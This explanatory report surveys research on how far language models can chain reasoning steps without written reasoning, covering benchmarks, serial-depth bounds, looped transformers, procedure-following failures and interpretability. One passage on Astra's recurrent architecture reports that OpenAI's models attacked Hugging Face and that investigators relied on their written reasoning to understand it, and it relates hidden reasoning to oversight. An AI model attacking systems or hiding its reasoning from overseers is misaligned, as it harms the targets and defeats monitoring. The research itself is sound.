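| Ulm | Find the longest river, then the capital | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | Find the birth city, then the river, then the capital | 20% | 0% |

Since the last part of the question never changes, the drop is due to the added lookups. The percentages come from 20 attempts in the first and last rows and 50 in the other two, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. The 20% should also be compared with guessing. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that carried out only the final step could guess from about six elements. Four right answers out of 20 are therefore weak evidence that Astra completed the longest chain.

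Added hops don't always lower the score. Another question begins with the grain used to make sake. Astra answered it correctly every time, even when the question identified sake only as the national drink of a country with a particular flag. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

The test has only 24 prompts, and repeating them shows how consistently a model answers those questions, not how well it would answer new ones. But it does show a weakness in the time scale, because Astra failed chains that Subramani estimates would take people who knew the facts less than two minutes, well below Astra's estimated horizon.

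### The No-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Index

*nocot-bench* (Nanda, 2026) introduces a more systematic measure, the No-Chain-of-thought Reasoning Index (NCRI), built from the tasks used earlier as examples of good and bad design. The NCRI sorts items into difficulty levels and gives each model one score across all levels. Version 15.2, from September 2026, covers 284 models.

1. Generators write most of the items. There are 20 item banks, on tasks such as sudoku, shortest paths and tracking changes to a list. The exceptions to fresh generation include graduate-level science questions, school mathematics contests and a public set of word problems.

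2. Nanda divides the items into 76 levels, usually by the number of steps or the size of the problem. All models take the 64 standard levels, which contain 1,652 scored items. The top 35 models also take 12 harder ones. A hard level counts only if at least two models score significantly above its chance floor, and half of the 24 candidates failed this test.

3. A statistical fit gives each level a difficulty, b, and each model an ability, θ. With c as the chance floor, the probability of a right answer is

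P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × sigmoid(θ − b)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If ability equals difficulty, the sigmoid is one half, and the model gets halfway from the chance floor to a perfect score.

4. The published score is 100 + 14.43 × θ. A model with a score of 100 has an ability equal to the average difficulty of the standard levels. Each additional ten points doubles the odds of solving an item without a lucky guess, at any level.

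The chance floor matters most in the task closest to the register, in which a model applies steps such as "if it is even, halve it; if it is odd, add 5" to a number from 1 to 20. The hardest standard level has 14 items with six to eight steps each. Four of them have the same answer, so a model that always gave that answer would reach the floor of 28.6%. A model with a score of 100 would be expected to get about 29% right, almost all of it from guessing, and one with a score of 170 about 64%.

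The index also needs evidence that a model answered without reasoning. Nanda applies three tests to each reply and marks it wrong if the model reasoned first, even if the answer is correct. A reply is unverified if the provider doesn't report a count of reasoning tokens. Older replies have less of this evidence. Connection failures, empty replies and answers that break off early count as missing data, not errors. For invalid replies, Nanda recommends publishing a range, with the lower figure counting them as wrong and the upper figure leaving them out.

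The number of steps in a task poorly predicts its fitted difficulty for models. The last column gives the index score at which a model would perform halfway between chance and a perfect score.

| Hardest standard level | Difficulty | Chance floor | Index score for halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 conditional arithmetic steps | 4.83 | 28.6% | 170 |
| Expression with 8 to 12 operations | 3.68 | 8.3% | 153 |
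| Shortest path among 12 points | 3.68 | 12.0% | 153 |
| Potion colors | 3.58 | 16.7% | 152 |
| 11 to 13 changes to a settings file | 1.89 | 5.3% | 127 |
| Three facts in a row | 1.86 | 5.3% | 127 |

In the potion task, the prompt lists 30 rules, one for the color that each of ten potions turns with each of three ingredients. The model gets a starting color and a few ingredients and has to name the final color. One of the hardest standard items has only four steps. The generator doesn't let a color repeat within a sequence, so with ten colors it can't produce long ones. According to *The NCRI domains*, the task mostly involves finding the right rules rather than following steps. The settings-file task lists up to 13 changes, but many concern settings that don't affect the answer, and the model has to find the ones that do.

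The conditional steps are the best measure of depth in the index, because only the length of the chain changes from level to level. Even so, a wrong intermediate number can lead to the right answer. One of the hardest standard items starts at 12 and goes through 3, 8, 4, 2 and 1 to 10. The five steps after the first turn the 20 possible numbers into only nine answers, and two different numbers chosen at random would lead to the same answer about one time in 12.

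Long arithmetic expressions can also contain operations that don't affect the answer. Expressions with 26 operations have a fitted difficulty of 3.21, lower than the 3.68 for those with 8 to 12. One likely reason is that whole-number division often makes part of an expression irrelevant. In a published item with 16 operations, one part reduces to 1 divided by 26, which rounds down to 0. The next step multiplies this by −61, but a model can ignore the −61 because multiplying 0 by any number gives 0.

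The index is therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how many steps a model can take. The comparisons also depend on the mix of tasks, since parallel checking and factual knowledge count toward the same score as step-by-step work. Nanda requires a model to cover at least 16 of 19 task areas before it gets a rank. Scores from version 15.2 can't be compared with earlier ones, because Nanda recalculated all the difficulties.

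The index ranks 272 models in almost the same order as a 50% time horizon based on language models' estimates of human solving times (rank correlation 0.997). This agreement makes the ranking more credible, but neither measure counts internal steps.

### Why layers limit serial steps

A transformer can do a huge amount of work in parallel, but its layers must run one after another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit with opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of simple operations a model can perform between readable points, such as the tokens it writes.

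A network's depth is calculated by breaking the network down into operations that take at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three because it takes four additions at once, then two, then one. The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition limits the circuit's size because a large enough table could store every answer in a shallow circuit. Levesque similarly used limits on storage to dismiss a complete book of sums. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally impractical, but the depth of any working circuit is an upper bound on the true depth.

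For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of a prompt adds only 20, so filler tokens can provide much more parallel work but very little extra depth. Writing a chain of thought is different, because each new token starts another pass through all the layers.

The bound of 11,662 counts tiny operations inside the network, such as single additions. One register instruction may take many of these, so the bound doesn't mean that the model can follow 11,662 instructions. The number of layers doesn't cap the number of instructions, because a model can merge instructions in parallel.

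*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies two problems: testing whether a string belongs to a regular language, meaning a set of strings that a finite state machine can recognize, and deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve all cases of either problem at every input length. Both can be solved if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the length, as in Liu and colleagues' proof. Doubling the layers could therefore be enough to go from 100 steps to 10,000. This result is about what a transformer could do with suitable weights, and a trained one may fail after far fewer steps.

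### Recurrent depth and the dispute over Astra

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Looping a 16-layer block four times gives the same depth as an ordinary 64-layer network, with far fewer separate weights. The depth for each token is still limited if the number of loops is limited. Some other designs remove that limit. In a recurrent network that passes its internal state from token to token, for example, the bound calculated by Brown-Cohen and colleagues grows in proportion to the length of the text, even if the model writes no readable steps.

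*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* summarizes what was known in early September 2026. The Information had reported that Astra was a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then said that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he didn't say how many loops it used or how depth was counted. The post's guess is three or four loops. It leaves open whether OpenAI could raise the number after training, as researchers did with the academic model Huginn, using up to 64 loops.

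Some critics consider the change dangerous whatever the exact number. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) called it "potentially reckless" because investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. Raschka replies that looping doesn't itself suppress written reasoning and has much the same effect as adding ordinary layers or using a larger model. Raschka also suggests that the original report may be based on a misunderstanding of the method.

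It is puzzling that a model no more than twice as deep as GPT-4 could do so much better without writing down its steps. A modest increase in depth may have a large effect. The post on Astra's architecture cites a rough result from *Think Fast* that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the time horizon. If that held generally, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. But the comparison behind this figure had several confounders, and according to the post, looping will probably help less than adding new layers.

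Subramani offers a more specific explanation. An ordinary model that works out an intermediate answer in a late layer can't then use facts stored in earlier layers. A loop sends the intermediate answer through the same layers again, giving the model another chance to find the next fact. This would remove the ordering problem that Balesni and colleagues described, although their experiment showed that correct order alone was not enough. According to Subramani, OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general intelligence, an explanation that doesn't identify a mechanism.

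Comparing Astra with older models can't show whether recurrent depth explains their different results, because the models also differ in size and training. A better experiment would test one looped model on the same new items with different numbers of loops, keeping its weights and prompts fixed. If extra loops raised accuracy much more on long chains than on equally hard questions that need only parallel work, recurrent depth would be the likely cause.

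## How far do models follow a procedure they are given, and what does failure show?

A model that is allowed to write out its steps doesn't have to fit them all into one forward pass. If the prompt also states the procedure, the model only has to carry it out. Models still fail when the problems are long enough, and researchers disagree about what these failures mean.

### Arithmetic with up to 95 steps

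In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, each prompt contains two numbers, x and y, and a list of steps. S1 is x, S2 is y, and every later step combines two earlier results, as in "S5 = S4 / S2". The prompt tells the model to show each step and then put the final result between tags. The researchers gave 55,000 of these prompts to 15 open models, ranging in size from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights to Kimi K2.5, with 1.1 trillion.

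On average, the models' first answer was right for 63% of the 5-step items and 20% of the 95-step items. Counting a correct later answer hardly changed the average, so the models rarely corrected themselves. Accuracy fell by a further 23.85 percentage points when steps could refer to results up to seven lines back instead of only the most recent ones.

The table gives results for eight of the models. The last two columns compare 5-step with 95-step items, in percentage points.

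| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Fall in outputs with a readable answer | Rise in outputs with too few steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 12.5 | 12.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.3 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| Magistral Small | 47.2 | 42.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 38.6 | 4.4 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.7 | 60.8 | 45.8 |
| Sarvam-30B | 12.1 | 51.0 | 35.9 |
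| Mistral 7B | 1.5 | 15.3 | 39.8 |

The models failed in different ways. On long items, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model often gave no readable answer, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking nearly always answered but left out steps. gpt-oss-120b often answered at once without writing any steps, so the last column gives little information about it.

Some right answers in this test are weak evidence of the procedure. One published item starts with x = 8 and y = 7 and has five steps:

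- S3 = S1 + S2
- S4 = S3 − S2
- S5 = S4 − S2
- S6 = S4 − S2
- S7 = S2 + S5

S6 is never used, and the other steps cancel to leave x, so the answer is 8. A model could get this answer by copying the first input. For this item, gpt-oss-120b wrote only the answer.

Some wrong answers are also weak evidence that a model failed to follow the procedure. Repeated multiplication produced results as large as 10^190, but the scorer compares answers to three decimal places, so a model that carried out every step and sensibly rounded a huge result would get no credit. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, although the researchers found that the size of the answers doesn't fully explain why accuracy declines with length.

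### What a constant error rate predicts

If a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one, it completes n steps correctly with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 95 steps correctly only 38% of the time. A model can therefore have learned a procedure and still fail most long items because it gets about one step in a hundred wrong.

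However, a constant error rate per step doesn't fit the averages above. To get 63% of 5-step items right, a model needs an accuracy of about 91.2% per step, since 0.912^5 ≈ 0.63. At that rate it would get only about 0.015% of 95-step items right. The actual figure was 20%, more than a thousand times higher.

One likely reason is that the average combines very different models and items. If half of all cases had a step accuracy of 99% and the other half 79%, the averages would be 63% at 5 steps and 19% at 95, with nearly all the successes on long items coming from the stronger half. Failures unrelated to length could produce the same averages. If 33% of outputs failed because of something like a formatting mistake, and the rest had a step accuracy of 98.7%, the averages would again be 63% and 19%. We can't determine from the two published averages which explanation is right, or what the error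 rate of any particular model is.

The same formula shows how much a small improvement can matter. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define a model's horizon as the number of steps at which its success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a 50% success rate, a model with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has a horizon of 693. On a test with one step per item, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher.

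### Models that continue their own errors

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. Their prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model gets one word and must add its value to a running total, then output the new total. If the total is 12 and the next word is worth −7, the answer is 5. The model doesn't have to recall facts or make a plan, because the prompt gives every value and the word in each turn determines which one to add.

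Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The models also became less accurate at single additions as the conversation went on, even when the scorer started from the model's previous total.

A model's accuracy could fall over a conversation because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even though the conversation stayed the same length.

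Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They say it happens because a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to contain another. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning never referred back to those answers. In models that do show it, one early mistake may lead to 20 wrong totals in a row, so those totals are much weaker evidence than 20 failures on separate items.

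In another test, the models got many words at once and could reason before giving the sum. The table shows the longest list each model could add with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Words |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps, if its errors were independent. But Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model can add the values in any order, or several at once, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 could follow 2,176 steps that each depend on the one before.

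### Following a finite state machine

In a finite state machine, the order of the inputs usually matters. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, gave models the complete rules of such machines, using unrelated words for the states and actions. A typical rule is "From cat, on action red, go to desk." On each turn, the model gets an action and outputs the new state.

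The models received two scores. Turn accuracy is the share of turns that are right given the state the model last reported, even if that state was wrong. Task accuracy counts a turn only if that turn and all earlier ones were right. Suppose the machine should go from cat to desk to lamp, but the model reports "cup" instead of "desk" and then correctly follows the rule for cup. The second turn counts toward turn accuracy but not toward task accuracy.

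With four states and five actions, larger Qwen models did better on both measures, but the best, Qwen3-235B, had a task accuracy of only about 50%. The smaller models' turn accuracy fell during the conversation, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

Accuracy also depended on the numbers of states and actions, even when the number of rules was the same. The researchers compared a machine with 2 states and 40 actions to one with 40 states and 2 actions, each with 80 rules. After 50 turns, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a task accuracy of about 50% on the first machine and 100% on the second. Even 50% requires about 98.6% accuracy per turn if errors are independent, so the model was clearly using the rules.

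Samiei and colleagues suggest that the first machine is harder because a model has to find the right rule among 40 that start from the same state. That can't be the whole explanation, because the second machine has 40 rules for each action. Perhaps models search mainly by the state, which comes first in every rule. Rewriting the rules with the action first would test this. The number of steps was the same for both machines, so length can't explain the difference.

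Accuracy collapsed when the researchers gave two actions per turn and made the models answer directly. It recovered considerably when the models could reason first, which let them write down the state between the two actions.

### From applying rules to guessing

A model may also apply the procedure to easy items but stop trying on hard ones. Petty, Hu and colleagues found evidence of this in *RELIC* (July 2026) using formal grammars, which are lists of rules for building strings of symbols. For example, one rule might be that S consists of A followed by B, and others might define what A and B can consist of, until every part is a symbol such as "t43". The model gets a grammar and a string and has to decide whether the rules can produce the string.

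The reference procedure tries the possible ways of dividing the string until it finds a complete derivation or shows that none exists. For a given grammar, the number of steps in standard methods grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as many steps.

The researchers generated 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules for combining parts, and strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested eight models in spring 2025. The table gives the average of each model's accuracy on strings that belong to the grammar and its accuracy on strings that don't, so guessing scores 50%.

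| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 |

The better models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all eight models scored about chance on the largest grammars. GPT-4.1 mini accepted nearly every 50-symbol string, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings of any length.

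Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models as either an attempt to apply the rules or a guess based on something else, such as the length of the string. Attempts to apply the rules were most common on short strings and became rare on longer ones. One model correctly rejected a string, but its stated reason was that the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. With only two possible answers, this kind of reasoning gives the right one about half the time.

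The number of tokens the models wrote also peaked early, at about a tenth of the limit, and then fell. OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same pattern. Petty and colleagues conclude that these two models also gave up on the correct method, which they call "quiet quitting". The evidence is indirect, although a model that had kept applying the method should have written more on longer strings.

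A model that switches to guessing may still know the procedure, since it used it on easier items. The test can't show whether the model would have solved the harder ones if it had kept using the procedure. The eight models are also old by late-2026 standards, so their scores don't indicate where current models would start to guess.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute about such failures concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, four puzzles whose size they could control.

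The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

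The models solved small puzzles reliably, but their accuracy on all four types of puzzle fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their token limits. When Shojaee and colleagues put a correct algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

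The paper concludes that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and had trouble following logical steps. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, written by a longtime critic of language models and published in Communications of the ACM, cites the results as further evidence that even reasoning models can't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections, the first about output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. Some outputs included a statement that the pattern continued and that the model would stop to keep the answer from getting too long.

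The second objection was that some items had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs. The first version of the Apple paper included such items and counted every answer to them as a failure.

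Third, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that they could state the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that they could have worked it out themselves, because the program appears in many textbooks. It is no evidence that they could carry out the 32,767 moves. Lawsen also ran few trials and acknowledged that most of the failures began well below the output limit.

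In a blog post, Sean Goedecke suggested that beyond eight or nine disks, a model decides there are too many moves to work through and looks for a shortcut instead. The test then measures whether the model can find a shortcut rather than whether it can follow the sequence. This switch resembles the change of strategy in the grammar test.

Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised paper that dropped the impossible River Crossing items and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but defended their main conclusions. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, when the solution still fits easily within the output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. In River Crossing, most models failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most likely token, so random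 sampling does not explain the failures either.

These answers address the output limit but not accumulating errors. A model that makes one mistake per hundred moves will make its first at about move 100 on average, however long the puzzle is. It would solve 73% of the five-disk puzzles, 8% of the eight-disk ones and almost none of the ten-disk ones. We'd therefore expect an early first mistake from a model that has learned the algorithm but carries it out imperfectly.

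The result with the supplied algorithm also fits this explanation, because supplying an algorithm would not help a model that already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues tried the checkers puzzle partly because models were less likely to have memorized its solution, and supplying the algorithm made no difference there either. So something other than ignorance of the algorithm was causing the failures in both puzzles.

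### Later tests of the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To remove the output limit, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, which shows that output length was not the only problem. But it still had to get all 255 moves right, and splitting them across short prompts doesn't prevent errors from accumulating.

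The River Crossing results changed much more. When tested only on solvable puzzles, the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This is probably because a boat for four allows a simple routine, in which one pair ferries the others across one pair at a time. For 100 pairs, that takes 197 crossings. A boat for three requires more planning. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that a puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. The test also shows that the model could produce nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the routine was simple.

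In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorized solution would be wrong, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy still fell sharply as c grew.

They explain the collapse by small errors in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to select relevant earlier tokens. In their account, these errors build up over a long text, and the model outputs a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. The accuracy depends on two numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of independent directions in which an error can push the output. It equals the probability that the sum of the squares of q standard normal random numbers is below q / (rc²). When q = 2, this becomes

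accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The next table compares this formula with a constant error rate. Both are set to give 98% accuracy on five disks, and the other values are predictions for complete puzzles, not test results.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 98% | 98% |
| 6 | 63 | 96% | 61% |
| 7 | 127 | 92% | 21% |
| 8 | 255 | 85% | 6% |
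| 10 | 1,023 | 51% | 0.4% |

Accumulating noise can explain why a model that is nearly perfect on five disks fails almost completely on eight, though a constant error rate can't. So a sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has changed its strategy or reached the limit of its reasoning.

Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula fitted most of their eight tasks well. A good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many gradual declines. A version of the formula in which noise builds up more slowly fitted about as well.

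The formula failed completely in only one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made the model follow one digit-by-digit method, and avoided the word "addition" in the prompt, the formula fitted. Noise and changes of strategy may therefore both occur in the same model.

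They also reduced multiplication errors by prompting the model to write each number as a polynomial, such as 3x² + 5x + 2 for 352, which labels each digit with its place value. With this prompt, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary one. The labels added no information about the numbers, so at least some of Flash's earlier failures came from losing track of digits, not from being unable to multiply.

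The pattern persists in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and again reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply as the number of moves grows. The point of collapse depends on the model and the prompt, so the thresholds from 2025 can't be taken as limits on the models of late 2026.

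### Lacking a procedure or failing to show it

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says. A person who loses track in the middle of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a model may have a procedure and still be marked wrong on an item because of a slip, an output limit or a faulty scorer. To show that the model lacks the procedure, a tester has to rule out these causes.

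| Possible cause of failure | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the procedure | State it in the prompt | Accuracy rises |
| The item or scorer is faulty | Solve every item with a separate program and score known right answers | Some items have no solution, or right answers fail |
| The answer is too long | Ask for a few steps at a time | The model succeeds in short outputs |
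| Small errors accumulate | Start each step from the correct state | Single steps are nearly always right |
| The model continues its own errors | Replace its earlier answers with correct ones | Later steps become more accurate |
| The model switches to another method | Require one method for all lengths | Accuracy becomes higher or declines more regularly |
| The model selects the wrong information | Add labels or rearrange the rules | Accuracy rises |

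These controls work best in combination, because changing one thing often changes another. For example, asking for a few moves at a time shortens each output but also removes the model's earlier reasoning. *LEAD* (2026) describes a useful comparison for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, in which the prompt always contains the best strategy. In one condition, the model makes as many moves as it can, then restarts from the position it reached. In the other, it sees only the current position, makes one move and writes down the new position. The output format also shows whether the model chose the wrong move or recorded the result of the right one incorrectly.

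Success on isolated steps doesn't establish that a model has the whole procedure, because the tester's program stores the state and starts each step. The model doesn't have to keep track of its place or decide when to stop. A model that passes this test but fails longer runs has the individual rules but may lack a reliable way to chain them. If it also completes moderately long runs on new items about as accurately as its step error rate predicts, execution errors better explain its failures on the longest runs.

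The strongest evidence that a model lacks a procedure is a consistent error on short items. If a model has the register's rules in its prompt and repeatedly skips the doublings in items with two or three instructions, neither output length nor a rare slip can explain the error. The model may still have misunderstood the instructions, which the tester can check by rewording the prompt and trying again. If a model fails only at 95 steps, the tester can conclude that it is unreliable at that length, but needs the controls to find out why.

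## Do studies of a model's internals agree with the tests?

Studies of a model's internals sometimes confirm the procedure its answers suggested, and sometimes find that a different method produced the same answers. The evidence is strongest for small networks trained on a single task. For large models, researchers have usually explained only part of how the model produces an answer.

### Reading a value and replacing it

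An activation is a number that a network computes while it processes a prompt. Researchers study activations mainly by probing and patching. In probing, they try to read a value from the activations, usually with a small classifier. In patching, they replace some activations with those from a different prompt to see whether the answer changes.

In the register item "start at 3, add 4, double, add 9, double", the register holds 7 after the first instruction. If a probe can read that 7, the network contains the information but may not use it. To test whether it does, a researcher could patch in the activations from an item that starts at 1, where the register holds 5 at the same point. If the network continues from the patched digit, its answer changes from 6 to 8. Patching in a 2 wouldn't test this, because 2 also leads to 6.

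Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, describe a case where probing alone suggests the wrong method. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Patching showed that the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Earlier researchers had found that the model's activations for the twelve months form a circle, like the hours on a clock face, which suggests that it instead moves six places around the circle.

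The researchers ran the prompt "6 + 8 =" and patched part of its activations into unrelated questions about months. At layer 18, this made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, patching activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model complete it with 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, these patches produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The patched answers also distinguished 9 from 21, which a position on a circle of twelve months could not do because both numbers lead to September.

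When Llama-3.1-8B got a month question wrong, it had often done the addition correctly and gone wrong only in converting the sum to a month. Answer-only scoring treats these cases as complete failures. The model got 82% of the month questions right for gaps of up to a year, and most of its errors came when it had to count past December. On questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching recovered the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time.

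The model used the same 28 neurons (individual units of the network) to add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general circuit like this is a reason to trust a model on untested cases, insofar as the circuit still controls the output. The mistakes about months show why this condition matters.

### Two ways to add on a clock

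In modular addition, numbers wrap around after a fixed limit, as the hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The model was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others. The researchers then worked out the model's method from its weights and activations.

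The method treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 + 3 becomes 300° + 90° = 390°. That is one full turn plus 30°, which points to 1. The network does this with sines and cosines. For a circle with angle w per step, it combines the two inputs using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a matching formula for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On one circle, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998 and the correct one scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that the closest wrong answer changes from circle to circle.

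Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by changing the network. Its predictions got worse when they removed any of the five circles from the output, and improved when they removed everything else. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with formulas without changing the network's accuracy. During grokking, this circuit formed well before the network's answers to new pairs improved, so testing it on new pairs would not have revealed the circuit at first. But the analysis took a lot of manual work on a tiny network, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks.

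Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. They called the first method Clock and reported that other networks reached the same perfect accuracy with a second method, Pizza. Pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers' places on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same straight line through the center, so the network only has to identify the line. The table shows both methods on a 12-hour clock with a radius of 1.

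| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: position of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 390°, or 30° | On the line through 15° and 195°, 0.26 from the center |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 390°, or 30° | On the same line, 0.97 from the center |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | At the center |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 300° | At the center |

Pizza fails when two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the center, which lies on every line. The networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. A Pizza network got 33% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one of its circles, and 91% when they left it three.

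Both kinds of network were right on every pair, so testing their answers could not distinguish them. The researchers instead compared how strongly each network favored the correct answer, which depends on the distance between the two numbers on the circle in Pizza but not in Clock. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in one network's output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Networks with ordinary attention tended toward Clock, and those with attention fixed at a constant value tended toward Pizza.

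Most of the networks may have used neither. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later study.

### Are Clock and Pizza the same procedure?

Two later papers dispute that these are separate algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues and examined groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. In both networks, the activations formed the filled disc that Pizza predicts. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible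 in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

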